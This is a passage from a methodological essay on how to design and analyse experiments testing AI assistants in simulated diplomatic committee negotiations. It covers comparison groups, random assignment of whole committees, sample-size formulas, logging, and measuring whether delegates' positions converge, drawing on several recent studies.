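In *Choose Your Agent*, between 28% and 38% of players, depending on the kind of help, never used the AI to make an offer. Any study in which AI is optional therefore has two effects to estimate. The effect of access is the difference between committees with the assistant and committees without it, counting every member whether or not they used it. A conference organiser considering whether to allow AI would want to know this effect. The effect of use is the difference the assistant makes to a player who consults it.

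Comparing users with non-users can mislead about the effect of use, because players choose whether to use the assistant. In the Delegate games, players who never delegated an offer earned 0.218 of the maximum gain, and those who did earned 0.201. This gap doesn't show that delegating made people worse off, because players who wanted AI help also reported finding the games harder, and players who found them harder generally earned less. Those who delegated might have earned even less without the Delegate.

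The usual solution starts from the effect of access:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ share of players who used the assistant

Access to the Delegate raised individual players' gains by 0.028, and 64.6% of players used it at least once, so the estimated effect of use is 0.028 ÷ 0.646, or about 0.043. The division makes the estimate larger but no more certain, and neither figure is statistically significant. The estimate also depends on the definition of use, which here treats a player who delegated one offer the same as a player who delegated all of them.

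The formula assumes that the assistant makes no difference to players who don't use it. This is reasonable for a pill, but not for a negotiation. Suppose that access to an assistant moves the flood-fund delegates' private positions an average of $6 billion closer to the middle, and that 60% of them use it. The formula gives an effect of $10 billion per user. But if the other 40% moved by an average of $3 billion because the users brought them better arguments, then the users moved by an average of only $8 billion.

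Researchers can estimate this spillover by giving the assistant to nobody in some committees, to two randomly chosen members in others, and to everyone in the rest. The members without access in the mixed committees show how much people change when only their colleagues have AI. *Choose Your Agent* also recommends requiring players to delegate during randomly chosen stretches of play. A committee simulation could require delegation in one randomly chosen drafting session. For the committee's final text, the effect of access is usually the one to report, since all the members share one outcome.

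### One party or every party

Giving the assistant to one party mainly tests whether it helps that party. NegoAI's *The Future of Negotiation*, a podcast page, reports results from an experiment in which 120 experienced negotiators simulated business deals. When only one side had a language model, buyers with AI gained 48.2% more than their counterparts, and sellers with AI gained 40.6% more. When both sides had one, joint gains were 84.4% higher than without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

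The page gives no margins of error for these figures and no account of how the negotiators ended up with or without AI. If they worked in pairs and the four conditions were equal in size, each condition would have had only 15 pairs. AI plausibly helps whichever side has it, but the percentages could easily be quite different in a second experiment.

Roldán-Monés found a weaker hint of the same pattern. Students with ChatGPT were 10.5 percentage points more likely to win against an opponent without it, but had no advantage against an opponent who also had it. That difference was not statistically significant either.

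In a committee, giving only one side the assistant is likely to shift the outcome towards that side, and researchers could easily mistake this effect for a bias in the model. If only Avara and Belsund have the assistant and the fund grows, the model may favour large funds, or the assistant may have made two poor countries better negotiators. Researchers can separate these explanations by rotating access. If the fund grows when Avara has the assistant and shrinks when Corland has it, the assistant is helping its user. If the fund grows in both cases, the model probably favours larger funds by default, and researchers can compare this bias with the effect of a deliberately slanted assistant.

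Giving everyone access to the assistant removes most of this advantage, except what comes from differences in skill. It also makes a loss of stance diversity more likely, because every proposal may come from the same source. NegoAI found that negotiators shared less information when both sides had AI, even though their deals improved. If that also happens in committees, members might reach a good text while giving each other fewer reasons in public, so the debate would show less thought than went into the text.

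The researchers must also decide whether players can see who is using AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested the effect of an AI label alone with 2,234 participants. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two members could close a deal. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all were people. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less. Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person.

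If everyone knows that Corland has an AI assistant, Corland might therefore do worse because of how the others react, even if the advice is excellent. The penalty could be smaller for a person who openly consults an AI than for a player who seems to be an AI, but Godazgar and colleagues did not test that. *Choose Your Agent* avoided the problem by hiding AI use, but warns that the benefits of the Delegate might disappear if the other players knew about it. Hiding AI use is better for measuring the effect of the advice itself, but less suitable for predicting what would happen at a conference where delegates can see each other's laptops. A large study could include both versions.

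### One drafter for everyone

An assistant can also work for the whole group by hearing from each party and drafting a text for all of them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment from January 2026 in which 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. Some pairs kept the deal they reached. In the others, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately for three minutes each and wrote a new proposal, which replaced the original deal only if both accepted it.

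The model had access to the negotiation and the original deal, but not the role briefs. It received information about a party's private interests only if the player described them or pasted in part of the brief. This arrangement is sensible for studying what people are willing to disclose, but it complicates the study of role fidelity, because a bad proposal could result from poor drafting or from a player leaving out something important.

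Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. The model added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. All 75 proposals had such terms, compared with 12 of the 75 original deals. Participants who had the AI step rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it.

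It is less clear that the new terms caused the satisfaction. The comparison pairs had no interview and no second proposal, so some of the satisfaction may come from the extra attention. Participants also knew from the instructions that the system would look for "win-win improvements", which may have made them more inclined to see one. An active comparison, such as three minutes for players to review the deal by themselves, would help separate these explanations. So would a scored role-play, where researchers could check whether each side gained points.

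The model could have either increased or reduced stance diversity. It proposed terms that most pairs had not thought of, so each deal covered more issues. But 70 of the 75 proposals included terms on payment or closing dates, and 65 dealt with the transfer, so the deals may also have become more alike.

This experiment was fairly harmless because either the buyer or the seller could reject the new proposal and keep the old deal. A committee also lacks that safeguard, because it can outvote a member. In the flood-fund scenario, a drafter told to maximise total points would propose the $70 billion deal that Corland's brief rules out, and the other three countries could outvote Corland and adopt it. Researchers should therefore watch most closely for steering when the parties share a drafter, and should either require unanimity or record which parties each draft leaves worse off.

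### What to log

A record of who had access is not enough to explain an effect. If half the committees adopt the same clause, the researchers need to know whether the assistant suggested it, who copied it into a draft and who voted for it afterwards. The log should include:

- every prompt and every answer, with the time and the stage of the talks
- the hidden instructions to the model, including any part of a role brief that it received
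- the exact model version and settings, since a product can change under the same name
- what the player had written before seeing the AI's suggestion, and what they submitted afterwards
- any AI text that players copied into speeches, proposals or amendments
- delays and failures, including turns on which a player had to continue without the assistant
- any use of other AI tools, which the researchers will probably have to ask about

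Qian and colleagues give the dated release of each model they used, which is good practice. Susskind and colleagues recommend testing the bots again after any change of model. A conference that lasts several days should fix the version in advance, or committees on the last day may have a different assistant from those on the first.

Researchers can find copied text fairly easily by comparing the assistant's answers with the drafts. Ideas that players put into their own words are harder to trace, so it helps to ask players soon after each session where their main proposals came from.

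Conversations between people are even harder to record. The MIT team kept its bots out of the live talks partly because negotiators interrupt each other, whisper and walk away from the table. Its students also exchanged text messages and handwritten notes that the learning platform did not capture. A researcher with a complete record of the AI but an incomplete record of the people may credit the AI with an idea that someone raised in an unrecorded conversation.

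## Comparison groups, random assignment and sample size

In April 2026, the Harvard Kennedy School hosted the AI Negotiation Challenge, a two-day online simulation of a conference on Arctic security. The Geneva Graduate Institute, a partner, announced in *AI Negotiation Challenge – Global Simulation 2026* that more than 30 teams of three to five people would take part, and that every team would use AI to plan, explore scenarios and draft.

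Neither this announcement nor the one from UArctic mentions any teams without AI, which limits what anyone can learn from the event. If the delegations' positions were closer at the end than at the start, the reason might be AI or two days of talking. The organisers could still find out what teams use AI for and what goes wrong under time pressure. A single case can show that something is possible, for example that an assistant can persuade a delegation to give up its own red line. But it can't show how often that happens, or whether the delegation would have given way without AI.

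Participants' impressions can't replace a comparison group. Executive Education Blog's *Navigating COP30* interviews four people who represented Vietnam in an earlier edition of the exercise, which simulated a climate conference. They found AI good at spotting where the parties agreed and disagreed, and thought the most effective teams treated it as a "thinking partner". They may be right, but good negotiators may also be better at using AI. The four had also taken a course that covered negotiation, and the time difference meant they worked from about 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. local time. Either the course or the lack of sleep could have affected their results.

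Comparing teams with better and worse assistants would be no easier, because a skilful team probably built a better assistant. According to Frontline Associates' *2026 Global Simulation* (2026), the organisers offered every team video tutorials on building its own AI negotiation assistant.

The organisers don't appear to have published any conclusions from the April event. They did produce a report on a forum for researchers and diplomats, but Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Negotiation Forum* dates that meeting to January 2026, before the simulation. In the autumn, the forum's website still listed AI's impact on judgement and "collective deliberation" as a subject to explore, through a survey of practitioners and focus groups. These methods can show how negotiators use AI and what they think of it, but not what they would have agreed without it.

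### Which comparisons to include

A study needs different comparison groups for different rival explanations.

| Comparison | What the players have | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The same briefs and time limits, but no assistant | The committee would have ended up in the same place anyway |
| Active comparison | Equal time with documents, a search engine or a human coach | Extra preparation or attention made the difference |
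| One shared model against several | The same model for everyone, or a different one for each player | Any AI help reduces variety, even from different models |
| Known-influence test | An assistant that the researchers have told to favour an outcome | The study found no steering because it couldn't detect any |

The active comparison is easy to leave out, and researchers who omit it can badly overrate an assistant. In *AI-Mediated Negotiation*, Duddu, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tested Trucey, an AI coach they built to prepare people for workplace negotiations such as asking for a promotion. In a pre-registered experiment, 267 people prepared with a written handbook based on negotiation theory, an ordinary language model or Trucey. Trucey reduced people's fear by 0.27 standard deviations more than the ordinary model did. Without the handbook as a comparison, Trucey would have looked like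 a success. But people who used the handbook felt more empowered than those who used either AI tool, by 0.40 standard deviations, and found it easier to use.

These results measure only how people felt about preparing alone, so they don't show who would have negotiated the better deal. It is also unclear why the handbook did better. Duddu and colleagues suspect that people wanted an overview of the whole task, which a chat gives only in pieces, but acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of interacting with an AI. Testing a handbook in chat-sized pieces, or a chatbot with a table of contents, would help separate the two.

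In a committee simulation, the active comparison group could receive a briefing pack with the same facts that the assistant draws on. A search engine would be more realistic, since delegates without AI would normally use one, though many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results. A human coach is the most demanding comparison, because it tests whether AI differs from any other helpful outsider, but coaches are expensive, vary in quality and have their own leanings.

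Comparing committees that share one model with committees that use several is mostly useful for studying stance diversity. If all four flood-fund delegates propose grants after consulting the same model, they may all have taken the idea from it. If they also all propose grants after consulting four models from different companies, the models may have similar tendencies, or the briefs may make grants the obvious choice. The no-AI committees would help distinguish these two explanations.

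With four models, the researchers should use each one in a quarter of the shared-model committees, because any single model might be unusual. In the other committees, they should rotate the models among the roles. Otherwise, Corland might do well only because it always has the best assistant.

The known-influence test helps interpret a study that finds no effect. If committees with an ordinary assistant end up with the same size of fund as committees without AI, the assistant may not have steered them, or the study may have been too small to detect its influence. A study that also misses the effect of a deliberately slanted assistant was probably too weak to detect a subtler effect.

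### A trial with an active comparison

The best available model for an active comparison comes from research on political discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot before a group discussion improves it. The analysis covered 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three.

Each participant read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

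- In 128 groups, each member discussed their view with a chatbot, which had instructions to help them examine it without persuading, praising or criticising.
- In 132 groups, each member wrote down their thoughts alone, guided by the same three questions about their view, what they knew and assumed, and how an opponent might reason.
- In 131 groups, each member watched an unrelated video.

The groups then discussed the policy in a text chat for ten minutes, with no AI involved. A language model scored each relevant message for qualities such as how well the writer justified a position, whether they respected counterarguments and whether they looked for common ground. A group's score was the average of its message scores.

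Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had reflected alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. Reflecting alone made almost no difference, at 0.05 standard deviations.

Both comparison groups were necessary. If the only comparison had been with people who watched the video, nobody could have told whether the chatbot helped or whether any seven minutes of reflection would have done the same. Reflecting on the same questions in writing had so little effect that reflection alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the chatbot also replied to people, and a human interviewer with the same instructions might have worked just as well.

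The advantage over written reflection is less certain than the advantage over the video. It shrinks to 0.23 standard deviations (p = 0.054) if the group's score weights each member equally instead of each message. Almost all the benefit came from groups whose members started on opposite sides. Among the 88 groups without opposing views, the three conditions scored about the same, although a modest difference would be hard to detect with so few groups.

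Using the same model, Google's Gemma 4, as both chatbot and judge is questionable because it may have given higher scores to people who had picked up its way of arguing. Li and colleagues had another Google model rescore every message, and the two models' group scores correlated at 0.88. Human raters also scored a sample of 108 messages, and their totals correlated with Gemma's at 0.70. This agreement makes a large bias less likely, but human scores for all the groups would have been better.

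The trial also shows how misleading an event without comparison groups can be. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed by an average of 0.56 points on the seven-point scale in the chatbot groups, 0.45 points after written reflection and 0.37 points after an irrelevant video. The narrowing after the video was about two thirds of that in the chatbot groups. If everyone had used the chatbot, as everyone was to use AI in the Arctic simulation, researchers might have credited AI with all 0.56 points.

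The chatbot may not have caused even the remaining third. The reported p-values are for convergence of opinions within each condition, not for differences in convergence between conditions. The measurement also starts after the reflection stage, so it misses any earlier narrowing. By then, 30% of the chatbot users had already changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video.

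By the end, participants' opinions had shifted by about the same average amount in all three conditions (0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video), and in similar directions. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. That is plausible for a chatbot with strict instructions to stay neutral, but the trial did not test a slanted chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear how much steering it could have detected.

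The participants also spoke for themselves and had no decision to make. This trial can't show whether a delegate who reflects on the other side's reasons is more likely to find a trade that suits both countries or to become too sympathetic and forget the brief.

### Why whole committees should get the same condition

The main comparison should be between committees where everyone has the assistant and committees where nobody does. Giving it to a random half of the delegates in each committee would be simpler, but comparing the two halves would usually understate the AI's effect, because delegates influence each other throughout the session. If Avara's assistant suggests an insurance pool and Avara proposes it, all four countries now have the idea, so the delegates without AI no longer show how a committee without it would behave. Mixed committees are still useful for measuring that spillover.

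Ideally, the researchers form the committees first and then assign each one to a condition at random. If the committees have different chairs, rooms or start times, the researchers should randomize separately within each chair, room or start time, so that one excellent chair doesn't end up with all the committees with an AI assistant.

Li and colleagues worked in the opposite order, assigning individuals at random and then grouping people who had the same condition. With this method, people can drop out before the groups are formed. Of the 1,465 people they recruited, 292 did not end up in a complete group. If more people had given up on the chatbot than on the video, the remaining participants might have differed in patience or interest in politics. Dropout was similar in all three conditions, so this is probably not a serious problem.

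Assigning whole committees reduces how much a researcher learns from each delegate, because people in the same committee tend to end up with similar results. If someone gives a brilliant speech in favour of loans, the whole committee hears it. Twenty delegates from one committee therefore provide less information than twenty from twenty different committees.

The within-committee correlation, usually written as ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of all the variation in an outcome that lies between committees. At 0, people in the same committee are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 they are identical. With m delegates in each committee, the formula is:

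equivalent number of independent delegates = total delegates ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten committees of 20 delegates and a correlation of 0.2 between members of the same committee, the number of delegates is divided by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The 200 delegates therefore provide about as much information as 42 independent people. The 0.2 is an assumption, and a pilot could provide a better figure.

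| Committees | Delegates in each | Total delegates | Equivalent independent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 42 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 45 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 125 |

Doubling the size of the committees adds almost no information, whereas splitting the same 200 people into committees of four triples the information. The tripling may be slightly overestimated, because people in small committees hear more from each other and might become more alike.

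Ignoring the correlation can produce false positives. In the example with 20 delegates per committee, treating all 200 delegates as independent would make the margin of error less than half its proper size. The result would then be statistically significant about 37% of the time for an assistant that has no effect, instead of the intended 5%.

In a role-play, Avara and Corland want different things from the start, so their raw positions will differ even if the whole committee has moved in the same direction. The researchers should first compare each player with the average for that role, so that an Avara player who wants $10 billion more than the Avara average counts the same as a Corland player who wants $10 billion more than the Corland average.

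### How many committees

Some outcomes belong to the committee as a whole, such as the size of the adopted fund or the average gap between the members' private positions. Each committee then supplies one number, however many delegates it has. The number of committees needed in each condition is roughly:

committees per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

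Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.25, or about 63, committees per condition. If adopted funds have a standard deviation of $10 billion, that effect is a shift of $5 billion. Comparing one kind of assistant with no AI would take 126 committees, which is 2,520 people with 20 delegates per committee or 504 with four.

This is a strong argument for small committees, and it is also why a single conference, however large, provides little evidence about the AI's average effect. If the Arctic simulation's organisers had split 30 teams into ten committees of three parties and given AI to half of the committees, they would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about two standard deviations or more, which would be enormous.

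For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the fund pays out loans, the calculation uses the proportions expected without AI (p₁) and with it (p₂):

committees per condition = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

About 55 committees per condition are enough to detect a difference if half choose loans without AI and three quarters choose them with AI. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 per condition, so a smaller study could easily miss a modest shift in the final vote.

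Li and colleagues show how hard it is to reach these numbers. They report over 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.30 standard deviations. By the simple formula, 80% power requires about 175 groups per condition. They had about 130, which gives roughly 68%. They adjusted for the policy, the group's initial opinions and its members' backgrounds, which makes the estimates more precise. These adjustments would raise power to 80% if they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

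Every extra comparison needs more committees. With 63 committees per condition, a study with all five conditions (no AI, an active comparison, one shared model, several models and a slanted assistant) would need 315 committees, or 1,260 people in groups of four, slightly more than Li and colleagues had. A smaller study should focus on the comparison that matters most for its question, such as the active comparison for convergence or the several-models condition for stance diversity.

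### Using each committee twice

A cheaper design has every committee negotiate once with AI and once without. Some committees bargain harder than others in both sessions, and comparing each committee with itself removes that difference. The formula becomes:

committees in total = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here, r is the correlation between a committee's results in the two sessions. The study needs about 32 committees in total if r is 0.5 and about 51 if r is 0.2, instead of 126. Both formulas are approximations, and an exact calculation adds a committee or two.

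The saving comes with a serious problem called carry-over, in which the first session affects the second. A committee that heard about the insurance pool from an assistant in the morning may propose it again in the afternoon, when nobody has AI. The members will also have got to know each other and practised negotiating.

Half the committees should therefore start with AI and half without, so that ordinary practice affects both conditions equally. The assistant's effect can still carry over into a later session without it. Suppose the assistant raises the fund by $10 billion, and committees that used it in the morning keep $6 billion of that increase in the afternoon. Their two sessions then differ by only $4 billion, while committees that start without AI show the full $10 billion difference. The average is $7 billion, so the study understates the effect by 30%.

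Using a different scenario for the second session should reduce carry-over, though players may still have learned a style of bargaining from the assistant. Shuffling players into new committees could make carry-over worse, since those who had used AI would take what they learned into several committees.

The researchers can analyze only the first sessions, which no earlier session could have influenced. But with 32 committees, that leaves 16 per condition, enough to detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more. If the assistant suggests ideas or teaches people how to negotiate, using separate committees for each condition is worth the extra cost.

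### AI in the no-AI group

A no-AI group may still be influenced a good deal by AI that its members used to prepare. For example, the *2026 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* of SSUNS, a secondary-school conference, bans AI completely during the conference, including for real-time negotiation strategy, but lets delegates research and brainstorm with it beforehand. A delegate can therefore follow every rule and still arrive with a position that a chatbot suggested.

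SSUNS also runs final draft resolutions through an AI detector, treats flagged text as pre-written, and may remove the clauses or make the delegates ineligible for awards. This may discourage cheating, but a detector examines only the wording, so it is unlikely to catch a delegate who asks an AI on a phone which bloc to join or who rewrites an AI's idea by hand. Detectors can also flag text that a person wrote. In an experiment, removing flagged clauses would change the outcome being measured, so it would be better to keep them and record that they were flagged.

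If committees in the no-AI condition secretly use AI, the two conditions become more alike and the measured effect of the assistant shrinks. Suppose the assistant has an effect of half a standard deviation, and 30% of the no-AI committees secretly get the full benefit of a similar tool. The difference between the conditions falls to 0.35 standard deviations, and the number of committees per condition needed to detect it rises from 63 to about 129.

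The best way to keep participants from looking for outside information is to hold the sessions in a supervised room, on devices that open only the study's own software. This is impossible with volunteers at home, but researchers can at least ask participants in every condition afterwards whether they looked elsewhere, and make clear that their answers won't affect their pay. Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had looked for outside information, "such as using a search engine or another AI/LLM". Some people will deny it, so the answers give only a minimum for how many did. A useful briefing pack may also make players less tempted to look elsewhere.

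The main analysis should keep every committee in the condition it was assigned to, including those that confess. Those committees may be the most ambitious, or may have found the scenario hardest, so removing them from only one condition would make the comparison unfair.

Some players who have an assistant will avoid using it, as in *Choose Your Agent*. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), a fuller report on Trucey, six of the interviewees rejected practising with an AI, whatever the potential benefits.

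### What players know about each other

Godazgar and colleagues found that an AI label alone can leave a player with worse deals. *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation* (Bahmani, 2026) reports two experiments in which some negotiators learned that their opponent had used AI for training or assistance. In one, students negotiated with each other in a laboratory. In the other, working adults negotiated online with AI opponents they believed were human.

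Knowing about the AI had no overall effect on what people achieved. Women tended to get worse results when they knew, while men's results stayed about the same or rose slightly. Bahmani had expected women to worry about confirming a stereotype and men to feel their status was threatened, but the data supported neither explanation. The evidence for a difference between men and women is mixed and comes from two-party negotiations, so it is too early to expect the same in a committee.

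If players in the AI committees know that everyone in their group has an assistant, and players in the other committees know that nobody in their group does, any difference between the committees combines the effect of the advice with the effect of knowing about it. One solution is to tell all players the same true thing, for example that some people in the study have an AI tool and others don't. Players would then know whether they had one themselves, but not whether the other delegates did.

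This works best online, where players can't see each other's screens. In a classroom, players will soon find out who has AI, and those without it may feel unfairly treated or try harder to compensate. To measure the effect of awareness itself, the researchers need another condition in which players hear that the others may have AI but nobody receives it. The statement has to be true, so the researchers could tell players that each of the others had a small chance of receiving an assistant, then use only the committees where nobody did.

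### Registering the plan

A study of three effects with four comparisons has at least 12 results to report. The risk of at least one false alarm rises from about 14% for three independent tests to 46% for 12. Researchers who choose their main result after seeing the results can nearly always find one to report.

Advance registration makes selective reporting harder. Researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data, and readers can compare it with the final report. Bahmani registered both experiments on the website AsPredicted. One hypothesis was that men would do better when they knew about their opponent's AI, but the dissertation reports only a slight tendency in that direction. Without a registered prediction, it would be easy to present the result for women as the only one Bahmani had been looking for.

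The plan for a committee simulation should specify one main measure for each effect, the most important comparisons and the number of committees. It should also specify how to handle a delegate leaving halfway through, because this will certainly happen. Dropping the whole committee, replacing the delegate and continuing with three countries are all defensible, but they can give different results. Researchers can still run further analyses if they label them as exploratory in the report.

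### Running many small groups

Online platforms make it realistic to run a study with 126 committees, which few universities could do in classrooms. Li and colleagues used Deliberate Lab, an open-source platform that lets researchers set up live group experiments without programming. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88 experimenters created 597 experiments on the platform in 12 months, with 9,195 participants. That averages about 15 people per experiment, so a study with 126 committees would be much larger than most.

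Participants on the platform can wait in a lobby, read instructions and pass a comprehension check before they join a group, so people who drop out early don't disrupt a group. The software can sort participants by their survey answers, for example to make sure that each group includes opposing views. Many groups can run at the same time, and experimenters can see who has gone quiet and send them an attention check. The platform also works with models from several companies, which the shared-model comparison requires.

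Experimenters can replace an unresponsive participant in the middle of a session. This keeps the group on schedule, but a replacement Corland player hasn't heard the earlier arguments and has no private position from the start of the talks. Experimenters can also edit the AI's instructions while an experiment is running. That is useful in a pilot, but in the main study both the instructions and the model version should stay fixed.

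The drawback is that this format leaves out much of Model UN. Li and colleagues' groups were three strangers typing to each other under assumed names for ten minutes, with no corridor conversations, blocs or resolution to draft. Their chatbot also had no web search, which many delegates would expect from an assistant today. A sensible compromise would be to run the large experiment online with committees of four, then repeat the most important comparison in a few dozen longer committees that meet in person. If the effect is similar in both, there is much more reason to believe that the online result applies to a real conference.

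## Measuring whether positions converge

The resolutions that committees adopt are the easiest results to compare, but they are no evidence that positions converged. A majority may have outvoted some members, and others may have made a trade.

Even sincere support for a text is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI system that writes statements for groups to endorse. About two thirds of the time, participants said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Yet about 60% of the time, they also said their view had not changed.

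Researchers therefore need the players' private positions, and they need them more than once.

### Three measurements

Players should report their private positions after reading the role brief, after preparing and after the talks. The first reports show how far apart the parties start, the second show what changed during preparation, and the third show what changed during the talks.

The distance between a committee's members is the average gap between pairs of them:

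distance = sum of the gaps between every pair of members ÷ number of pairs

Suppose the flood-fund players' briefs leave the means open, and each player says how much of the money should go out as grants, from 0 (all loans) to 10 (all grants). Corland starts at 1, Drovia at 3, Belsund at 6 and Avara at 8. The six gaps between them are 2, 5, 7, 3, 5 and 2, so the distance, which is the average gap, is 4.0.

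The next table gives invented averages for many such committees.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after reading the brief | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Distance after preparation | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Distance after the talks | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Fall during the talks | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Total fall | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Over the whole exercise, the distance between players' positions fell by 2.0 with AI and by 1.6 without it, so the assistant increased convergence. Most of the change with AI happened while the players were alone with the assistant, which left less distance to close when they met, much as in a scenario with a ceiling effect. If the researchers asked for positions only before and after the talks, they would find that the distance fell by 0.6 with AI and by 1.4 without it, and they might wrongly conclude that AI makes players stubborn.

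With random assignment, the researchers could avoid this mistake by comparing only the final distances, 2.0 and 2.4, since the two sets of committees would have had about the same starting distance. But they still wouldn't know when the change happened, which is a useful clue to its cause.

Li and colleagues asked for opinions at all three points. In the seven minutes before the group discussion, the opinions of people who talked to the chatbot shifted by an average of 0.42 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 points for people who watched a video. During the discussion, the chatbot users' opinions shifted less, by 0.55 points compared with 0.70 for the video group.

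These figures show how far individuals moved, not whether they moved closer together. The chatbot users' two averages add up to 0.97 points, but their final opinions were only 0.73 points from where they began, so some people must have moved one way on their own and then back in the group. Early changes of mind also don't always reduce later convergence, since the gaps within groups still narrowed most in the chatbot groups.

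Li and colleagues measured the gap between a group's two most extreme members. In a group of three, this gap always rises and falls with the average gap between pairs. In a larger committee, it doesn't reflect movement among the members in between. If Drovia moved from 3 to 4 and Belsund from 6 to 5, the two extremes would still be 7 points apart, but the average gap between pairs would fall from 4.0 to about 3.7.

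Asking three times can affect the results, because people who have written down a number may feel committed to it or start thinking harder about the issue. Li and colleagues limited their opening survey to one question about the policy to avoid prompting people to reflect. In a committee study, researchers could also leave out the middle question in a random quarter of the committees and check whether the final distances differ.

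Measurements of convergence also have to cover the same people each time. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, participants could switch discussion groups. They changed their stance in only 6.4% of cases, so the range of views within a group changed mainly because people joined or left. Model UN delegates also change groups when they form blocs. If Corland and Drovia form one bloc and Avara and Belsund another, the distance within each bloc is 2, half the distance in the whole committee, although nobody has changed position. If Corland's player leaves, the distance among the other three is 3.3.

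### Persuaded by each other or by the same assistant

Delegates may end up closer together because they persuaded each other or made a trade, or because they asked the same assistant and got the same answer. The final distance between their positions could be identical either way. Four countries that each came to favour grants after an argument have tested the idea, but if one model recommended grants to all four, they may only seem to have reached that view independently.

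People's positions can converge even when they never talk to each other. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people in the United States ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted with an AI for a few minutes before deciding. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting with the AI reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

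This is surprising because the AI tended to side with the user. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the choice the user was already leaning towards. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

People probably converged because they learned something from the chats. Convergence was greater when the AI stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments, and was unrelated to chat length. It almost disappeared when the researchers instructed the AI to be more supportive of the user's leaning. An assistant might therefore bring players' positions considerably closer if it explains the other side's case, but have little effect if it mostly encourages players to defend their briefs.

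Timing provides the simplest evidence that positions converged because of a shared source. If the distance between players' positions falls before they meet, they can't have persuaded each other. But part of the assistant's influence may appear only later, when players repeat its ideas in the talks, so researchers need other evidence too.

The direction in which players move can help show whether the assistant influenced them. Before the study, the researchers can ask the assistant for a recommendation without giving it a role brief. Suppose it suggests 7 on the grants scale. Belsund starts at 6, and the other three countries average 4. If Belsund's players usually move up towards 7, they are probably following the assistant, and if they usually move down, they are probably responding to the other delegates. Corland's players reveal less because they start at 1 and would move up in either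 case. The test doesn't work if the assistant recommends something near the middle, where the delegates might end up anyway.

Researchers can also compare players who never met. They can take Corland's player from one committee and the other three players from three different committees, and calculate the distance between their positions. If positions in these made-up committees are almost as close as in the real ones, something common to all the committees probably caused the convergence. If positions are close only in the real committees, the members probably influenced each other. The same calculation for committees without AI shows how much the role briefs alone contribute.

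Positions can converge before the talks without players copying the assistant's conclusions. The assistant may have explained why Avara needs grants, so that Corland's player considered the argument a few hours early. Li and colleagues suggest that something like this happened with their chatbot, and that its users gained part of the benefit of a discussion before it began. Researchers could tell from the assistant's log whether it recommended a figure or only explained the other countries' interests. A briefing pack is also a shared source, which is another reason to include an active comparison.

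Careful wording can distinguish a player who was persuaded from one who conceded as part of a trade. Researchers might ask, "What would your country choose if it could decide this issue alone?" A player who gave up loans in exchange for a donors' board should still answer "loans". A separate question about what the country would now accept should reveal the concession.

### The player's opinion and the country's position

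A student who plays Corland may personally find Avara's case for grants convincing and still represent Corland faithfully. Researchers should therefore use separate questions to ask players what their country would prefer and what they themselves think is best.

If only the student's personal opinion moves, the assistant or the other delegates have changed the student's mind but not how the student plays the role. If both the opinion and the country's position move, the student may have started to treat their own opinion as the country's. If only the country's position moves, the student may have found a better way to achieve the goals in the brief, or may have given in. Deciding which happened requires assessing role fidelity.

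Li and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann, and Tessler and colleagues studied people who spoke or chose for themselves. It is hard to predict how assigning roles would change the results. Players might resist the AI's arguments because their job is to defend the position in their brief, or they might concede more easily because they don't personally hold that position.

### The Habermas Machine

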